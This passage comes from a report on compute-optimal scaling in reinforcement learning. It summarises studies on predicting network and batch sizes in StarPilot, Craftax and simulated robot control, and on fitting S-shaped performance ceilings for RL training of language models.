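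They fitted these formulas on budgets up to 10<sup>16</sup> operations and tested them at 10<sup>17</sup>. In StarPilot, the predicted settings gave an average score of 32.0, and the best settings they tried gave 32.3. In Craftax, the scores were 63.5 and 64.8. At 10<sup>18</sup> operations, the predicted network size was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but these errors lowered the win rate by less than 4 points.

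The two formulas give batches of about 570,000 and 240,000 observations when extended to OpenAI Five's compute (derived). OpenAI used batches of one to three million timesteps. The formulas come from much simpler games and the extrapolation is very long, so they cannot show that OpenAI's batches were too large, but they support the general idea that longer training runs benefit from larger batches.

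The best network size did not always grow with compute. In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10<sup>14</sup> operations, worse at 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and better again at 10<sup>15</sup>. Zheng and colleagues therefore left the 10<sup>14</sup> results out of their Craftax formulas.

Zheng and colleagues think the reversal came from a quirk of the game. Agents first learn to fight enemies, which is relatively easy. They later discover that entering the dungeon is more rewarding, and because the first level's door is always open, they stop fighting. An agent that replaces one skill with another doesn't need a larger network, and a smaller one can play more games for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues connect this switch to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. They conclude that a single scaling law may not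 apply to every environment.

OpenAI's reward function also had many parts, so the same thing could have happened in Dota 2. Berner and colleagues could not have detected it, because they did not train full-scale agents with different network sizes.

The relationship between settings also depends on the algorithm. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) studies methods, such as Q-learning, that estimate the future reward of each possible action. These methods store past experience and train on it repeatedly, so a developer can use extra compute for a larger network or for more updates per piece of data.

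Fu and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots, with networks from 256 to 4,096 units wide and batches from 4 to 4,096 examples. Small networks did best with small batches, and larger networks could use larger ones. This differs from the earlier theory based on gradient noise, in which the useful batch size does not depend directly on network size. Updating more times on each piece of data reduced the largest useful batch size.

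The reason is that these methods train the network on targets that it partly generates itself. A small network produces poor targets, and a large batch makes it fit them more closely, which worsens its predictions for situations outside the training data. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. To test the explanation, they trained a second network on the first one's targets without letting the second affect the first one's training. When a small network had produced the targets, even a large second network made poor predictions on new data.

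Like Hilton and colleagues, they avoided forecasting the score, which they call "arbitrary and not predictable". Instead, they fitted rules for dividing a budget between network size and the number of updates, then extended those rules to larger budgets. Their work is evidence that developers can predict good settings, a narrower result than predicting skill.

### Ceilings in language-model training

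Reinforcement learning on language models has produced forecasts at much larger budgets, though over shorter ranges. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a model's success rate on held-out mathematics problems rises with training compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub> ÷ *C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

Here *R* is the success rate after compute *C*, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

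For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 45,000. The fits exclude the earliest part of training, which does not follow the same pattern, and the method works only for stable training recipes.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and changing the training objective also raised it considerably. Other choices, such as the order of the training problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better at small budgets were worse at large ones. The methods in DeepMind's short ablations could also rank differently at larger budgets.

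A ceiling is difficult to estimate before a model gets close to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which performance rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, with no ceiling. Both fitted the results with an average *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.99. Forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics, but varied more for coding and planning. The two formulas must give different predictions at much larger budgets, because the S-shaped curve levels off.
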